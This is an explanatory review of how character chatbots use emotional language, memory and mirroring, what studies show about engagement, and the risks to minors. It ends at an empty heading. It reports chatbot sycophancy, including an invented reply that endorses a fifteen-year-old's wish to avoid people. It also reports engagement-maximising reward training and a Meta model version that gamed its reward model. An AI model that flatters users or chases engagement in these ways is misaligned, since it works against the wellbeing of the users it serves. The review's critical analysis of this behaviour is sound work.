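# Character chatbots that use emotional language, memory and mirroring: effects on engagement and risks for minors

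## Character chatbots and the claim made about them

A character chatbot is a computer program that talks as one consistent persona, such as a figure from a film, an invented friend or a romantic partner. The best-known website for them is Character.AI, where users write characters for other users to talk to. It had more than 20 million monthly users in October 2024. Character chatbots overlap heavily with AI companions, which are chatbots that people use, or companies market, for friendship, romance or emotional support, whether or not they play a character. The app Replika is an example of an AI companion.

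Critics of these products usually claim that chatbots keep people talking for longer by expressing feelings, recalling earlier conversations and echoing the user's mood, and that this harms children and teenagers. The claim sounds plausible, and legislators have begun to act on it. Assessing it requires defining these features precisely and examining what researchers have measured.

### How a persona and a memory reach the model

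Every such chatbot runs on a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict which words are likely to come next. The model stores nothing about the user between replies. Each time the user sends a message, the operator's software assembles a block of text, called the prompt, and the model continues it. Anything that makes the character seem the same from one day to the next must therefore come from the prompt or from the model's training.

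The persona is a piece of writing. In SillyTavern, a program for chatting with characters, the character description goes into every prompt, whether it is 200 tokens (the word fragments a model reads) or 2,000, according to SillyTavern's *Character Design* page. *Memory-Driven Role-Playing* (2026), a study of how well models hold a role, gives a fuller template. A "character card" describes the character's life history, core personality and manner in different situations, and the instructions tell the model to treat all this as its long-term memory. The model has to use the conversation so far, which counts as short-term memory, to work out which side of the personality suits the moment. A cheerful pirate can therefore turn gentle when the user turns sad, even if no one scripted the scene.

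Many personas are much thinner than that. *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI* (Lee and Joseph, 2025) covers 2.1 million English-language characters. Creators can write a definition of up to 32,000 characters, but only 4% of the bots had one, and only 33% had even the "long description", which is limited to 500 characters. Most bots are defined mainly by their greeting, the opening message that sets the scene for both the model and the user. The rest has to come from the model's training, which is presumably easier for the one in four characters that Lee and Joseph could trace to an existing book, game or series. Their sample counts obscure and popular characters equally, so the bots that people talk to most may well have fuller personas.

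Stored memories require a more complex system. *Embedded AI Companion System on Edge Devices* (Gupta and Hsu, 2026) describes a simple version for a children's toy that works offline. When the child says something, the software turns the sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and looks for stored notes with similar numbers. Notes that are similar enough go into the prompt, along with the latest messages, a profile of the child and the new sentence, and the model uses this prompt to write its reply. After the child has been quiet for a while, the system rereads the whole session, writes new notes, merges them with the old ones and updates the profile, which holds the child's name, age, gender and a guess at their personality.

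The system also gives each note a retention score, R = e^(−t/S), and deletes notes whose score drops too low. Here t is the number of days since the system last used the note, and S is a strength that starts at 1 and rises by 1 with every use. After three idle days, a note that the system has never used scores about 0.05, and one that it has used four times scores about 0.55. In theory, the system therefore keeps notes on whatever the child keeps coming back to, but Gupta and Hsu did not simulate the passage of time in their tests.

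ChatGPT, OpenAI's general assistant, also has a memory. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* distinguishes between saved memories, which a user has asked ChatGPT to keep, and chat history, which ChatGPT may draw on for relevant details in new conversations. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists files and connected apps such as Gmail as other possible sources of these details.

Behnam, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RealCompanion*, released ten people's real conversations with an AI companion, 27,218 messages over up to 120 days. Only 3.4% of the users' messages depended on something from earlier, and when one did, the earlier message was a median of 2,157 messages back. When the team gave models the same old messages labelled "memories" instead of "earlier messages", the models brought up the past 10 to 14 percentage points more often, even where the reply needed nothing from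 it. The sample is small, and two of the ten people account for 73% of the messages. Still, it looks as if companions often bring up the past when the reply would have made sense without it. A developer can make them do this more or less often by changing a word in the prompt.

### Four features in one reply

This invented exchange shows the features together. A fifteen-year-old has been chatting for some weeks with Captain Rowan, a chatbot that plays a starship navigator. She types, "I failed my chemistry test, ugh. I don't want to see anyone." Rowan replies, "Ugh. My heart sank when I read that. And after you sat up with those flashcards on Sunday! Honestly, I wouldn't want to see anyone either. I keep wondering what your mum will say."

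| Words in the reply | Feature | What the term means |
|---|---|---|
| "My heart sank when I read that." | Emotional language | Words that present the chatbot as having feelings, or that voice care for the user |
| "after you sat up with those flashcards on Sunday" | Memory | Stored facts or past messages that the system puts back into the model's input in later conversations |
| "Ugh" and "I wouldn't want to see anyone either" | Mirroring | Matching the user's mood, wording or opinions |
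| "I keep wondering what your mum will say." | Open-ended statement | A remark that invites a reply without asking a closed question |

A plainer chatbot might have told her that one test rarely decides a grade and that she could ask her teacher about a retake. That answer may well be more useful, but it gives her less to respond to.

These features overlap. Researchers often study emotional language as part of a wider relational style that includes validation and promises such as "I am here for you". They call a model relationship-seeking when it presents itself as a social partner and tries to build a bond. Open-ended statements are hard to tell from ordinary politeness, but *INTIMA* (2025), a benchmark of companionship behaviour in language models, offers a usable test. It counts a reply as a retention strategy if it tries to keep the user engaged beyond answering the question or clarifying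 what the answer requires. Asking what the girl's mother will say would count, because the chatbot doesn't need to know that to help with chemistry.

Mirroring can become sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Rowan's line about not wanting to see anyone is a borderline case, since it matches her mood and also endorses staying away from people. A chatbot can be sycophantic even if nobody writes that into its persona. Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), which advises the state's legislature, traces sycophancy in *AI Chatbots* (2026) to the way developers train and fine-tune models, including a technique that uses human feedback to steer their replies. This makes sycophancy harder to isolate in an experiment than memory, because a researcher can delete a memory store without changing the rest of the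 system, but a tendency to agree runs through the whole model.

Researchers can also vary a chatbot's style while keeping its advice the same. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (Neugnot-Cerioli, 2026) describes a two-day workshop where company teams and child-development experts wrote pairs of replies to the same teenager, who had fought with a jealous best friend. Both versions suggested talking to the friend once the two had calmed down, and offered nearly the same wording. The low-intensity version then pointed the teenager to a trusted adult. The high-intensity version opened with sympathy, a promise to be there and an invented memory of jealousy in the chatbot's own youth. A filter for harmful content would allow both. The workshop was a thought experiment among professionals, so it describes the difference in style well but did not measure the effect on teenagers.

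### Assistants that people use as companions

None of the four features is unique to character chatbots. *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI* (2026) sorts human-like behaviours in AI replies into 17 kinds, some so mild ("Glad you enjoyed it!") that most users would hardly notice them. Neugnot-Cerioli looks at behaviour rather than product type because a general chatbot "can become a companion in private".

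JCOTS also found the distinction between AI companions and chatbots that people happen to use for companionship "not meaningful from a policy standpoint", because the risks come from the underlying models and from design features that both kinds of product share, and because users ignore the marketing. ChatGPT was the favourite "companion" in a British survey of 13- to 17-year-olds that the commission cites, and a British government institute found that only 5% of people who used AI for emotional support went to a chatbot sold for companionship.

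But according to the commission's own report, when researchers simulated adolescents in a mental health emergency, general assistants responded appropriately more than 80% of the time, compared with 22.2% for companion products. So a parent can learn something from the label about how much care went into a product's safeguards. However, the label is a poor guide to which products people use for company. Where people turn to ChatGPT for comfort or friendship, evidence about it is relevant to whether emotional language, memory and mirroring do harm.

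### Three links in the claim

International bodies have taken up the concern. In 2025 UNICEF, the United Nations agency for children, added AI companions to the third version of its *Guidance on AI and children*. That November the International Telecommunication Union published the *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence and the Rights of the Child* (2025) with UNICEF and other UN bodies. It calls for built-in safeguards against "unhealthy emotional attachment by children" in any AI that mimics human interaction. UNICEF's policy brief *When AI becomes a friend* (2026) refers to growing recognition that conversational and relational AI pose "distinct and heightened risks for children". In a separate 2026 statement, UNICEF estimated from data on ten countries that more than 2 million children, one in ten, turn to AI for advice on things that worry them.

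These texts set out what governments and companies should do, based as much on precaution as on findings. UNICEF's own research brief (2026) notes "significant evidence gaps", starting with how many children use AI and what they use it for.

Samia Firmino, who reviewed more than a hundred AI companions and analysed 11 in depth, explains the concern in an interview on the agency's site, *The risky new world of tech's friendliest bots* (Firmino and Vosloo, 2025). Firmino says the apps describe their emotions and recall personal details, which builds a sense of intimacy and an ongoing relationship. They also offer unconditional acceptance, which can hold back skills that children learn from friction with real people and may foster dependency over time. Firmino adds that children are more likely than adults to treat a chatbot as human.

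That account contains three separate statements, and each could be false while the others are true.

The claim is that these features raise engagement. To show that a feature does, researchers have to give similar people chatbots with and without it and compare how much they use them. *AI Companions* (2026), from the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, found 276 dark patterns (designs that work against the user's interests) and 171 instances of anthropomorphism (here, human-like presentation) in five popular apps. The lab infers that the designs were likely intended to maximise engagement. That may be right, but the counts don't show whether the designs succeed.

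**The claim that more engagement or attachment causes harm** is hard to establish because lonely or distressed people may use chatbots more in the first place, so heavy users can be worse off even if the chatbot didn't cause it. JCOTS found a growing body of correlations between chatbot use and emotional harm, but little evidence that particular design features cause such harm across the population. It still recommended legislation because some users had suffered extreme harms.

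The claim that minors are more susceptible than adults rests mostly on developmental science. Neugnot-Cerioli points out that sensitivity to reward matures before the brain systems for impulse control and long-term planning, and that adolescents learn social skills partly through disagreement and rejection, which an agreeable chatbot doesn't provide. These findings are a good reason to expect a difference. A direct test would compare the same chatbot's effect on teenagers and adults. JCOTS describes the scientific evidence on minors' use of chatbots as limited.

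People most often assume the third statement, that minors are more susceptible than adults, but it is the least necessary to the concern about children. If chatbots harmed teenagers and adults equally, the teenagers would still be harmed. Greater susceptibility matters when a legislator wants rules that apply only to minors. The first two statements can also both be true without being connected, since a memory feature could lengthen the chats of contented users without affecting vulnerable ones. And one bad reply in a crisis can do damage without any extra engagement.

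### What the studies count

Much of the confusion in this field comes from citing papers for things they didn't measure. Engagement means how much people use a chatbot, in minutes, messages or return visits. Retention is one form of engagement, the share of users who come back after a given number of days. In many experiments, researchers record neither and instead ask participants how engaging a conversation felt. A participant can rate a conversation highly and still never use the chatbot again.

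Attachment is an emotional bond with the chatbot. An attached user may, for instance, be distressed when the service goes down or the character changes. Emotional dependence goes further, because the user relies on the chatbot for comfort and either finds this hard to cut back or has less room for other parts of life. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) draw on earlier research to make a similar distinction between frequent and problematic use, based on negative consequences, loss of control and the displacement of things the person values. A teenager can be fond of Captain Rowan, as readers are of characters in novels, and still sleep, do homework and see friends.

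These cases cannot be told apart from usage figures alone. In the conversations that Behnam and colleagues released, the busiest relationship ran to 12,627 messages over 115 days and the quietest to 115 messages over 36 days. The busiest averaged about 110 messages a day, which might reflect dependence, a long collaborative story or a cheerful habit. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), a paper on when companions should use their memories, warns against taking engagement or attachment as sufficient measures of a system's value. A high message count is not proof of harm either.

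Emotional dependence by definition includes a harm, either the loss of control or the crowding out of other things. Finding dependence among heavy users therefore identifies a harm, but it does not show that time with the chatbot caused it. Anyone who then cites dependence as the cause of lost sleep or lost friends may be counting the same harm twice.

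## Psychological theories of why people bond with chatbots

Most explanations of why people bond with chatbots come from older research on television audiences, desktop computers, human friendship and drug addiction. They emphasize different chatbot features, so experiments can test them against each other. For example, one theory predicts that a chatbot without a memory should be harder to grow close to, while another predicts that it matters more whether the chatbot talks about its feelings.

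### Bonds with people on a screen

In 1956 Donald Horton and Richard Wohl used the term "parasocial interaction" to describe television viewers' feeling that they knew a presenter who did not know them. By their criteria, quoted in *Ghosting the Machine* (Banks, 2026), such an encounter is "one-sided, non-dialectical, controlled by the performer, and not susceptible of mutual development". A bond that lasts between programmes is a parasocial relationship, and many researchers now also use that term for one-sided bonds with artificial characters. Cambridge Dictionary made "parasocial" its word of the year for 2025, with a definition that includes artificial intelligence.

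Presenters create the effect by speaking directly to viewers and pretending to react to their thoughts. Horton and Wohl observed that the more a performer seems to adjust to the audience's supposed response, the more the audience responds as expected. Presenters have to guess at that response, but a chatbot receives the user's actual words. The theory therefore predicts that mirroring strengthens the bond, and that people will feel closer to a character that adapts to them than to one that follows a script.

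But it is debatable whether a bond with something that answers back is parasocial. Schramm, in *Parasocial Interactions and Relationships*, calls a viewer's bond with someone on television one-sided because the viewer's reaction cannot reach that person. But when the girl tells Captain Rowan about her chemistry test, the chatbot replies about the test. Banks concludes that "parasocial" is the wrong label for chatbots. Banks defines reciprocity as each side's contribution depending on the other's, which requires neither intention nor equality. Parents and small children have very unequal relationships, and people read thoughts into their dogs, but these relationships aren't usually called parasocial.

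*When Human-AI Interactions Become Parasocial* (Maeda and Quan-Haase, 2024) treats conversations with chatbots as parasocial. It argues that a chatbot cannot grasp the situation it is talking about, so the exchange is two streams of one-way communication, one of which comes from statistical functions. The user supplies the missing context that makes it feel like a shared conversation. Users don't have to be deluded to do this, since they may treat a chatbot as a person out of politeness or for fun. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026) also uses the term "parasocial" for a bond with something that the user knows "is not reciprocating in kind", even if it responds and remembers.

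The two sides mostly disagree about what has to be mutual. Rowan and the girl clearly exchange messages, but the concern is one-sided because Rowan has nothing at stake in whether she passes chemistry. Banks is persuasive that the messages are mutual, which matters for research because a questionnaire written for television audiences may miss what happens when the character responds. Banks's claim that human and machine both develop is weaker for character chatbots. New memories change what goes into the prompt, but the character description usually stays as its creator wrote it.

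Saracini, Cornejo-Plaza and Cippitani (2025), in *Techno-emotional projection in human–GenAI relationships*, argue that chatbots' adaptive feedback creates an illusion of reciprocity that media figures cannot offer. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), a study of Character.AI users, suggests that this could make the bond stronger than a traditional parasocial one. If so, research on television would understate the effect of chatbots. Testing this would require comparing an interactive character with the same character in a form that cannot reply.

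### Politeness to a computer

Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass argued more broadly in the 1990s that people automatically apply social rules to computers, whatever they believe about the machines. Researchers call this claim Computers Are Social Actors, or CASA. *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) summarises their evolutionary explanation, which is that until very recently only living things behaved socially, so the human brain never developed a separate way of reacting to machines that do.

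The classic 1994 experiment tested whether people are polite to computers. Students learned facts from a computer, took a test and then read the computer's praise of its own teaching. Those who evaluated the computer on the same machine gave it an average score of 5.6 on an index of positive feeling, while those who used an identical machine in the next room gave it 4.5. The students seemed to be sparing the computer's feelings, even though it never called itself "I" or used emotional language. However, each group had only ten students, and when Heyselaar repeated the experiment in 2022 with 132 people, both groups averaged 5.7.

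Heyselaar suspects that the original effect depended on novelty, because people in the early 1990s had rarely encountered computers that behaved socially. The participants in 2022 may instead have assumed that the two computers were connected and been polite to both. But *Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect* also suggests that familiarity weakens the effect. It found that adults aged 18 to 29 no longer respond to computers in this way, while those aged 43 to 51 still do.

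These results undermine Reeves and Nass's claim that everyone reacts socially, regardless of age and experience. But they come from people using a bare desktop computer, so they don't show that people feel nothing towards a chatbot character that expresses emotion. If social reactions were automatic, reminding users that they are talking to a machine should change little. If Heyselaar is right about novelty, warmth towards chatbots should fade as people get used to them, perhaps soonest among children who grow up with them.

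### Seeing a mind in the machine

Reeves and Nass distinguished these automatic reactions from anthropomorphism, which means attributing human feelings, thoughts or intentions to something that is not human. *On seeing human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007) proposed the most influential theory of when people do this. In this theory, people use what they know about humans, above all themselves, to interpret anything that seems similar. They do it more when they need to explain or predict how something will behave, and when they lack the company they want.

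Rowan's "My heart sank when I read that" prompts the girl to draw on her own experience of disappointment. The theory therefore predicts that first-person claims of feeling make a chatbot seem more like a person, and that the same sentence affects a lonely reader more. Researchers can test these predictions by removing the claims of feeling and comparing how lonely and contented users respond.

Research outside chatbots gives some support for the role of loneliness. The review *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference* reports that people who felt cut off from others were more likely to describe their pets as thoughtful and sympathetic, and that reminding people of their social connections can make them anthropomorphise less. *Differential relationships between autistic traits and anthropomorphic tendencies* reports mixed results among 217 adults. Lonelier participants reported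 more anthropomorphism in their present lives, as the theory predicts, but those with more social ties scored higher on the overall measure, which included memories of childhood. Feeling lonely is evidently different from having few friends, so a study that only counts friends could miss the effect of loneliness.

A user could also see a mind in a chatbot without becoming attached to it, for example by believing that it has feelings but finding it tiresome. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) hypothesises two further links, each of which needs its own evidence: people who want connection anthropomorphise the chatbot more, and the more they do so, the more it affects their dealings with other people.

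### Confiding, and having it remembered

Social penetration theory, which Irwin Altman and Dalmas Taylor published in 1973, describes how relationships deepen, mainly through self-disclosure, which means telling the other party personal facts or feelings. *Tailored to you* (2026) explains that disclosure has breadth, which is the range of topics and the detail and time given to each, and depth, which is how personal the information seems. People grow closer as both increase. *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points* (2026) adds that people weigh a relationship's drawbacks against its rewards as it develops. Disclosure and liking also increase each other, according to research cited in *Beyond Small Talk* (2026), so it is hard to tell from a friendship which came first.

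Confiding in a chatbot carries different risks from confiding in a person. A classmate might laugh at the girl's test result or pass it on. Rowan will do neither, although the company that runs him may store what she types. Conversation can also make disclosure easier. *From Small Talk to Rapport* (2026), a study of robots, describes small talk as a low-stakes way to start sharing information and questions as a way to draw out more. Rowan's open-ended statement about her mother could have the same effect as a question. *Tailored to you* compares validating, agreeable chatbots to "openers", psychologists' term for people who are good at getting others to confide in them.

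The most distinctive prediction is that users should disclose more personal things from one session to the next, and feel closer as a result, when a chatbot has memory. Friends build on what they have already told each other, but someone talking to a chatbot without memory has to start again every time. An experiment with a single conversation would miss this effect. In the conversations from Behnam and colleagues, users' messages seldom depended on the past, but one well-timed recollection might be enough to make a person feel known.

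Evidence from earlier chatbots is mixed. *Beyond Small Talk* cites a study in which people's disclosures to a chatbot became more personal over repeated sessions. Heyselaar describes a three-week study in which ratings of the chatbot's likability and of intimacy fell with each conversation. The novelty may have worn off, or the chatbot may have been bad at building on what people had told it. Comparing versions with and without memory would help separate these explanations.

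Altman and Taylor were also writing about people who both had something to disclose. Rowan has no private life, so he can only match the girl's confidences with invented ones, and it isn't obvious that these work as well as true ones. *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points* sensibly treats theories of human relationships as "a testable scaffold" and does not assume that people relate to machines as they do to each other.

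### Substitutes and cravings

The social compensation hypothesis holds that people who have few good relationships look for substitutes. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) applies it to chatbots and describes how they could benefit isolated people by giving them an accessible outlet for their emotions. The hypothesis predicts that people with small social networks will use chatbots more for companionship, though not necessarily for homework or recipes. The paper's results were mixed, and it found no link between network size and how intensively people used chatbots overall.

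If the compensation hypothesis is right, heavy users may be lonely even though the chatbots are helping them. Compensation could still be harmful, for example if having a tolerable substitute made someone less inclined to look for friends. Researchers have to follow the same people over time to find out whether this happens.

None of these theories explains why someone would keep returning to a chatbot they no longer enjoy. In 1993, Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge proposed an explanation for the same pattern in drug use. They distinguished "liking", the pleasure something gives, from "wanting", the motivation to get it. In Berridge's experiments, rats that had lost almost all of the brain chemical dopamine stopped seeking food but still showed signs of pleasure when they tasted sugar. Robinson and Berridge argued that repeated drug use makes the dopamine system over-responsive to anything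 associated with the drug, so wanting can grow while liking stays the same or falls.

For chatbots, this suggests tracking users' enjoyment and their desire to return over several weeks. In a contented user, the two should rise and fall together, while a user who is becoming dependent should keep wanting the chatbot as the enjoyment fades. The distinction between enjoyment and desire also offers one reason why people's ratings of a conversation may not predict their later use.

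A month-long trial with adults measured liking and wanting separately, but even a clear gap between them would not establish addiction. Robinson and Berridge used "wanting" to mean a brain process that people may be unaware of. A questionnaire records what people say they want, and habit could produce the same answers. Saracini and colleagues suggest that intense chatbot use may be another technology-related addiction, but they compare it with other such addictions only in general terms. They also think a relationship with a chatbot could be disruptive without any addictive behaviour.

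### Why minors might be more susceptible

The argument about minors combines what they know about AI, how much they care about approval and how much they still have to learn about other people. Developmental research supports some of these points better than others, and each requires extrapolating from interactions with people to interactions with chatbots.

According to Epley and colleagues' theory, people rely on what they know about humans when they know little about the thing in front of them. Knowledge of machines should therefore matter, and young children have had the least time to acquire it. Maeda and Quan-Haase likewise expect users who don't understand language models to fill in more of the missing context. But Neugnot-Cerioli reports that many teenagers can know that a chatbot is not a person and still feel that it is someone, so lessons about AI may protect them less than one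 would hope. The CASA research even found the opposite age pattern, with the youngest adults reacting least to computers, although that study did not test teenagers with chatbots.

The research on approval is stronger. Neugnot-Cerioli reviews evidence that adolescents turn from their caregivers towards their peers and become more sensitive to social feedback. They can reason well in neutral situations but seem more prone to take risks when feedback from others, strong emotion or an immediate reward is involved. This evidence concerns human peers, and a chatbot's praise might not work the same way, because teenagers value approval partly for its effect on their standing in a group, and a chatbot's admiration won't make them more popular at school. If its praise does work the same way, it should affect teenagers more than adults.

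Neugnot-Cerioli cites an experiment in which teenagers with poorer relationships and more stress were especially drawn to a relational style, as the theories of anthropomorphism and compensation both predict. The reasons for concern also vary with age. Sensitivity to peers is a reason to worry about a fourteen-year-old, while not understanding how machines work is more of a concern for a six-year-old with a talking toy.

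The point about unfinished social learning depends on how teenagers learn from other people's reactions. When a friend takes offence at a joke the teenager expected to go down well, the teenager revises their assumptions and acts differently next time. Neugnot-Cerioli cites studies showing that people's ability to learn from such feedback is still changing during adolescence, but those studies did not show that an agreeable chatbot interferes with it. For that to happen, time with the chatbot would have to replace time with people, rather than only time spent watching television. A shy teenager might instead use Rowan to rehearse a difficult conversation before having it in person, which Neugnot-Cerioli counts among the possible benefits. Any loss of social skill would probably build up over years, so a month-long trial could easily miss it.

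## Live tests that trained chatbots for longer conversations

Companies can make a chatbot more engaging without a theory of why people bond with it. They record which replies keep users talking, train a model to recognise similar replies, and try the result on some of their customers. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) is an early account of this method from Chai Research, whose app offers chatbots that act as friends, mentors or fictional characters. The researchers tested the method on GPT-J, a tiny language model by today's standards. The app still has users, and accounts for 7.9% of reported use in *Beyond Her* (2026), a study of role-play companions, compared with 33.1% for Character.AI.

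### From chat logs to a reward model

Chai used two main measures. Mean conversation length is the average number of messages that users send per conversation. Day-30 retention is the share of new users who talk to the chatbot on the thirtieth day after their first conversation. The paper describes retention as the measure that companies usually want to raise, but testing it takes a month, so most of the experiments used conversation length.

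The training data came from 50 million partial conversations, each ending with a reply from the chatbot. Chai labelled a reply as engaging if the user sent at least K more messages after it. Suppose the girl sends six messages, Captain Rowan replies to each, and she then logs off. With K = 2, replies 1 to 4 are labelled engaging because she sent at least two messages after each of them. Replies 5 and 6 are not, because she sent only one message after reply 5 and none after reply 6.

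The rule gives a reply the same label whether the user stopped because she was bored or because she felt better and went to bed. A reply that wishes her goodnight will nearly always get the bad label, which is relevant to the manipulative farewells that other researchers have studied.

Chai then trained a second, smaller language model, called a reward model, to predict the label from a reply and the conversation before it. The reward model estimated the probability that the reply was engaging. The company left the chatbot unchanged. For every user message, the chatbot drafted N replies, usually four, and the software sent the one with the highest score. If the reward model gave four of Rowan's drafts 0.55, 0.71, 0.62 and 0.68, the girl would see only the second.

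### Longer conversations and returning users

Chai checked whether this worked by running A/B tests, in which a company randomly assigns users to different versions of a product and compares what they do. A reward model trained on 24 million rows of data, each consisting of one reply and the conversation before it, raised mean conversation length by about 50% over the same chatbot without a reward model. Each tenfold increase in training data added about 11 percentage points, and some of the 50% increase came from letting the reward model read more of the conversation.

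The paper's abstract says that a rise of up to 70% in conversation length "translates to" a rise of more than 30% in retention, but the two figures describe different systems. The retention figure comes from a thirty-day test that compared three reward models, with at least 10,000 new users in each group. One model predicted whether the user would continue the conversation, another whether the user would accept the reply without pressing the button for a different one, and the third whether both would happen.

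| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in day-30 retention |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user accepts the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Of the three models, the one that lengthened conversations the most had the smallest effect on retention, while the one that barely lengthened them had twice that effect. Keeping users in a conversation is evidently a different problem from getting them to return the next month. It isn't clear why the second model did so well, since all three reduced requests for a different reply by about 8%.

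These are also relative changes. If 10 in every 100 new users would otherwise have been active on day 30, a 30% rise would make it 13. Irvine and colleagues don't give the underlying rate, so readers can't work out how many extra people stayed. The paper is unfinished in places and gives the benefit of choosing K = 2 as "X%".

Even so, this is strong evidence that a company can train for engagement directly. Chai assigned users at random, the groups were large, and the versions differed only in how the software chose among drafts. The method also worked on a second version of GPT-J that other developers had trained. Conversations with that version were 54% longer than with Chai's original chatbot, although 16 percentage points of that increase came from switching chatbots.

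Chai's test is much weaker evidence about emotional language, memory or mirroring. A reward model scores the whole reply, and Chai did not analyse what the winning replies had in common. They may have been warmer or more flirtatious, or they may have made more sense. The ratings slightly favour the last explanation. Chai asked users to give some replies one to four stars, and trained reward models to predict those ratings. Using a model that predicted whether a reply would get at least two stars lengthened conversations by 8.7%, while using one that predicted whether it would get all four had no clear effect. Weeding out bad replies seems to have mattered more than finding excellent ones, as one might expect with a chatbot this weak. Memory can't explain much of the result, because the reward model received only the last 256 tokens of a conversation and so couldn't detect whether a reply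 recalled something from the week before.

The paper reports neither the users' ages nor any measure of their wellbeing. On one day in October 2022, half of the conversations on the app had ten messages or fewer, but 1.2% had more than 500 and one in a thousand had more than 5,000. A few conversations of that size can distort an average, so Chai calculated mean conversation length only from conversations of up to 100 messages. That is a reasonable statistical choice, but it means that the headline results don't show whether the longest conversations, which would worry a parent most, got longer.

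A later paper from Chai, *Blending Is All You Need* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), raised engagement in a way that had even less to do with a character's feelings. It used three fairly small models and picked one at random to write each reply. Users spent more time with this mixture than with any of the three alone, or with OpenAI's much larger GPT-3.5, and more of them came back. The comparison with GPT-3.5 may be unfair, because the small models used Chai's reward model to select replies and GPT-3.5 apparently did not. The gain over the three small models is more interesting. Lu and colleagues attributed it to more varied conversation, which would suggest that people keep talking partly because they enjoy not knowing what comes next.

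### Openings, questions and statements

Tests that change one thing at a time reveal more about particular features. University teams ran such tests in the Alexa Prize, an Amazon competition. When people said "let's chat" to an Alexa device, it connected them to one of the competing chatbots at random, and they could rate the conversation afterwards.

Pichl, Marek and colleagues (2020), in *Alquist 2.0*, expected a longer opening to lead to longer conversations. Their chatbot normally began by asking for the user's name, how they were and what hobbies they had. For a week in July 2018, it also asked half of the users about five more topics, including family, work and pets. The team compared 906 rated conversations with the short opening and 883 with the long one. Both groups averaged 13.1 turns, the median conversation in each lasted just under three minutes, and the average ratings were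 3.03 and 3.01. Asking more questions about people's lives did not lengthen conversations, at least when the questions were scripted. The comparison excludes users who hung up without giving a rating, some of whom may have left because of the extra questions.

The same team tested a simple form of mirroring, in which the chatbot sometimes began its reply by repeating what the user had said, with changes such as "my mum and dad" to "your parents". Over about 7,400 conversations, the average rating of how much people liked the conversation rose only slightly, from 3.49 to 3.53. The paper does not report whether they talked for longer. Repeating someone's words is also much cruder than matching their mood.

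Open-ended statements had a clearer effect, but on a different outcome. In *Effective Social Chatbot Strategies for Increasing User Initiative* (2021), Hardy, Paranjape and Manning wanted users of Stanford's chatbot to lead more of the conversation. An earlier paper on a Stanford chatbot, *Neural Generation Meets Real People* (2020), had found that repeatedly asking users to think of topics wore them out. So Hardy and colleagues randomly varied a single turn. Some users heard a question, such as what food they never tired of eating, others heard a statement, such as that ice cream was the chatbot's favourite food, and a third group heard both.

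People who heard only the statement gave answers that were 23% longer than those of people who heard only the question, a difference of less than one word (4.36 words against 3.55). Answers averaged 4.61 words after a personal opinion and 4.15 after a general remark, which fits the idea that people respond to a personal disclosure with one of their own, even when it comes from a smart speaker.

The team then removed the chatbot's questions from whole conversations. Users' messages again got slightly longer, but the number of turns hardly changed, averaging 21.3 when the chatbot kept all its questions and 21.1 when the team removed as many as it could. Ratings fell slightly, perhaps because the chatbot was bad at following up on topics users had chosen. Conversations were somewhat longer when the chatbot gave brief encouragements such as "I see" on a third of turns (25.8 turns against 24.0),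 although the difference was not statistically significant.

If these results carry over to Captain Rowan, "I keep wondering what your mum will say" might get the girl to tell him a little more without keeping her online any longer. But they may not carry over, because a modern language model can respond sensibly to almost any answer, which Stanford's chatbot could not. An open-ended statement may therefore lead to a longer exchange now than it did in 2021, but these tests don't provide evidence that such statements prolong conversations.

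### Meta's characters

Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed recent account of engagement training. It describes 15 successive versions of a model behind the characters that users can create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Unlike Chai, which had chosen among a chatbot's drafts, Meta retrained the chatbot itself. Paid annotators compared pairs of replies and picked the more engaging one. Meta trained a reward model on their choices, then trained the chatbot to produce replies that the reward model scored highly. It then released the new version, collected fresh conversations and repeated the process.

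From version 8 onwards, Meta tested each version on the public for seven days against the one before. The paper reports two measures of engagement. Breadth is the average share of the test period's days, or other time units, in which a user was active, and depth is total use among people who used the product at all. The largest rises were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth, from different versions. Nie and colleagues count seven of the eight public versions as improvements on both measures, but their detailed figures show a rise on both for only six.

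A week is too short to show whether people keep using a chatbot, and novelty could explain some of the gains. But most versions beat a predecessor that Meta had already trained for engagement, and Meta's models were far better than Chai's. Chai's result is therefore unlikely to have come only from removing nonsense from a bad chatbot's replies.

This training went wrong with Version 12. In conversations taken from real users, the reward model scored its replies higher than those of the previous version 70.7% of the time, which is unusually high, but depth fell by 2.9% when Meta released it. The chatbot had learned to write replies that scored well without appealing to people. Meta now treats rates above 65% as a warning sign.

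The company also considered signals similar to Chai's, including whether a user continued within ten minutes and whether they gave a thumbs-up. It decided not to train the chatbot directly on these signals and used them only to help select examples for an earlier stage of training. One reason was that people tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when chatbots are often flattering, so a model trained on this signal learns to flatter.

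The paper gives only limited evidence about which features increased engagement. The share of replies with a positive tone rose from 47% in the first version to 63% in the eighth, and characters became much better at sticking to their descriptions. But the largest jump in positive tone came with the eighth version, which showed no clear gain in engagement when Meta tested it. Pictures seem to have helped. Letting users ask for them raised breadth by 1.7%, and breadth rose by another 2.1% with the next version, in which characters also sent pictures unprompted. Each version changed many things at once, so these results don't isolate the effect of emotional language.

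Nie and colleagues describe automatic safety filters and adversarial testing before each release, and call the product a place for "entertainment, social connections and well-being". The paper reports no wellbeing measurements and no results by age, so it cannot show whether people who talked more were better or worse off, or whether teenagers responded more strongly than adults.

### Training for affection

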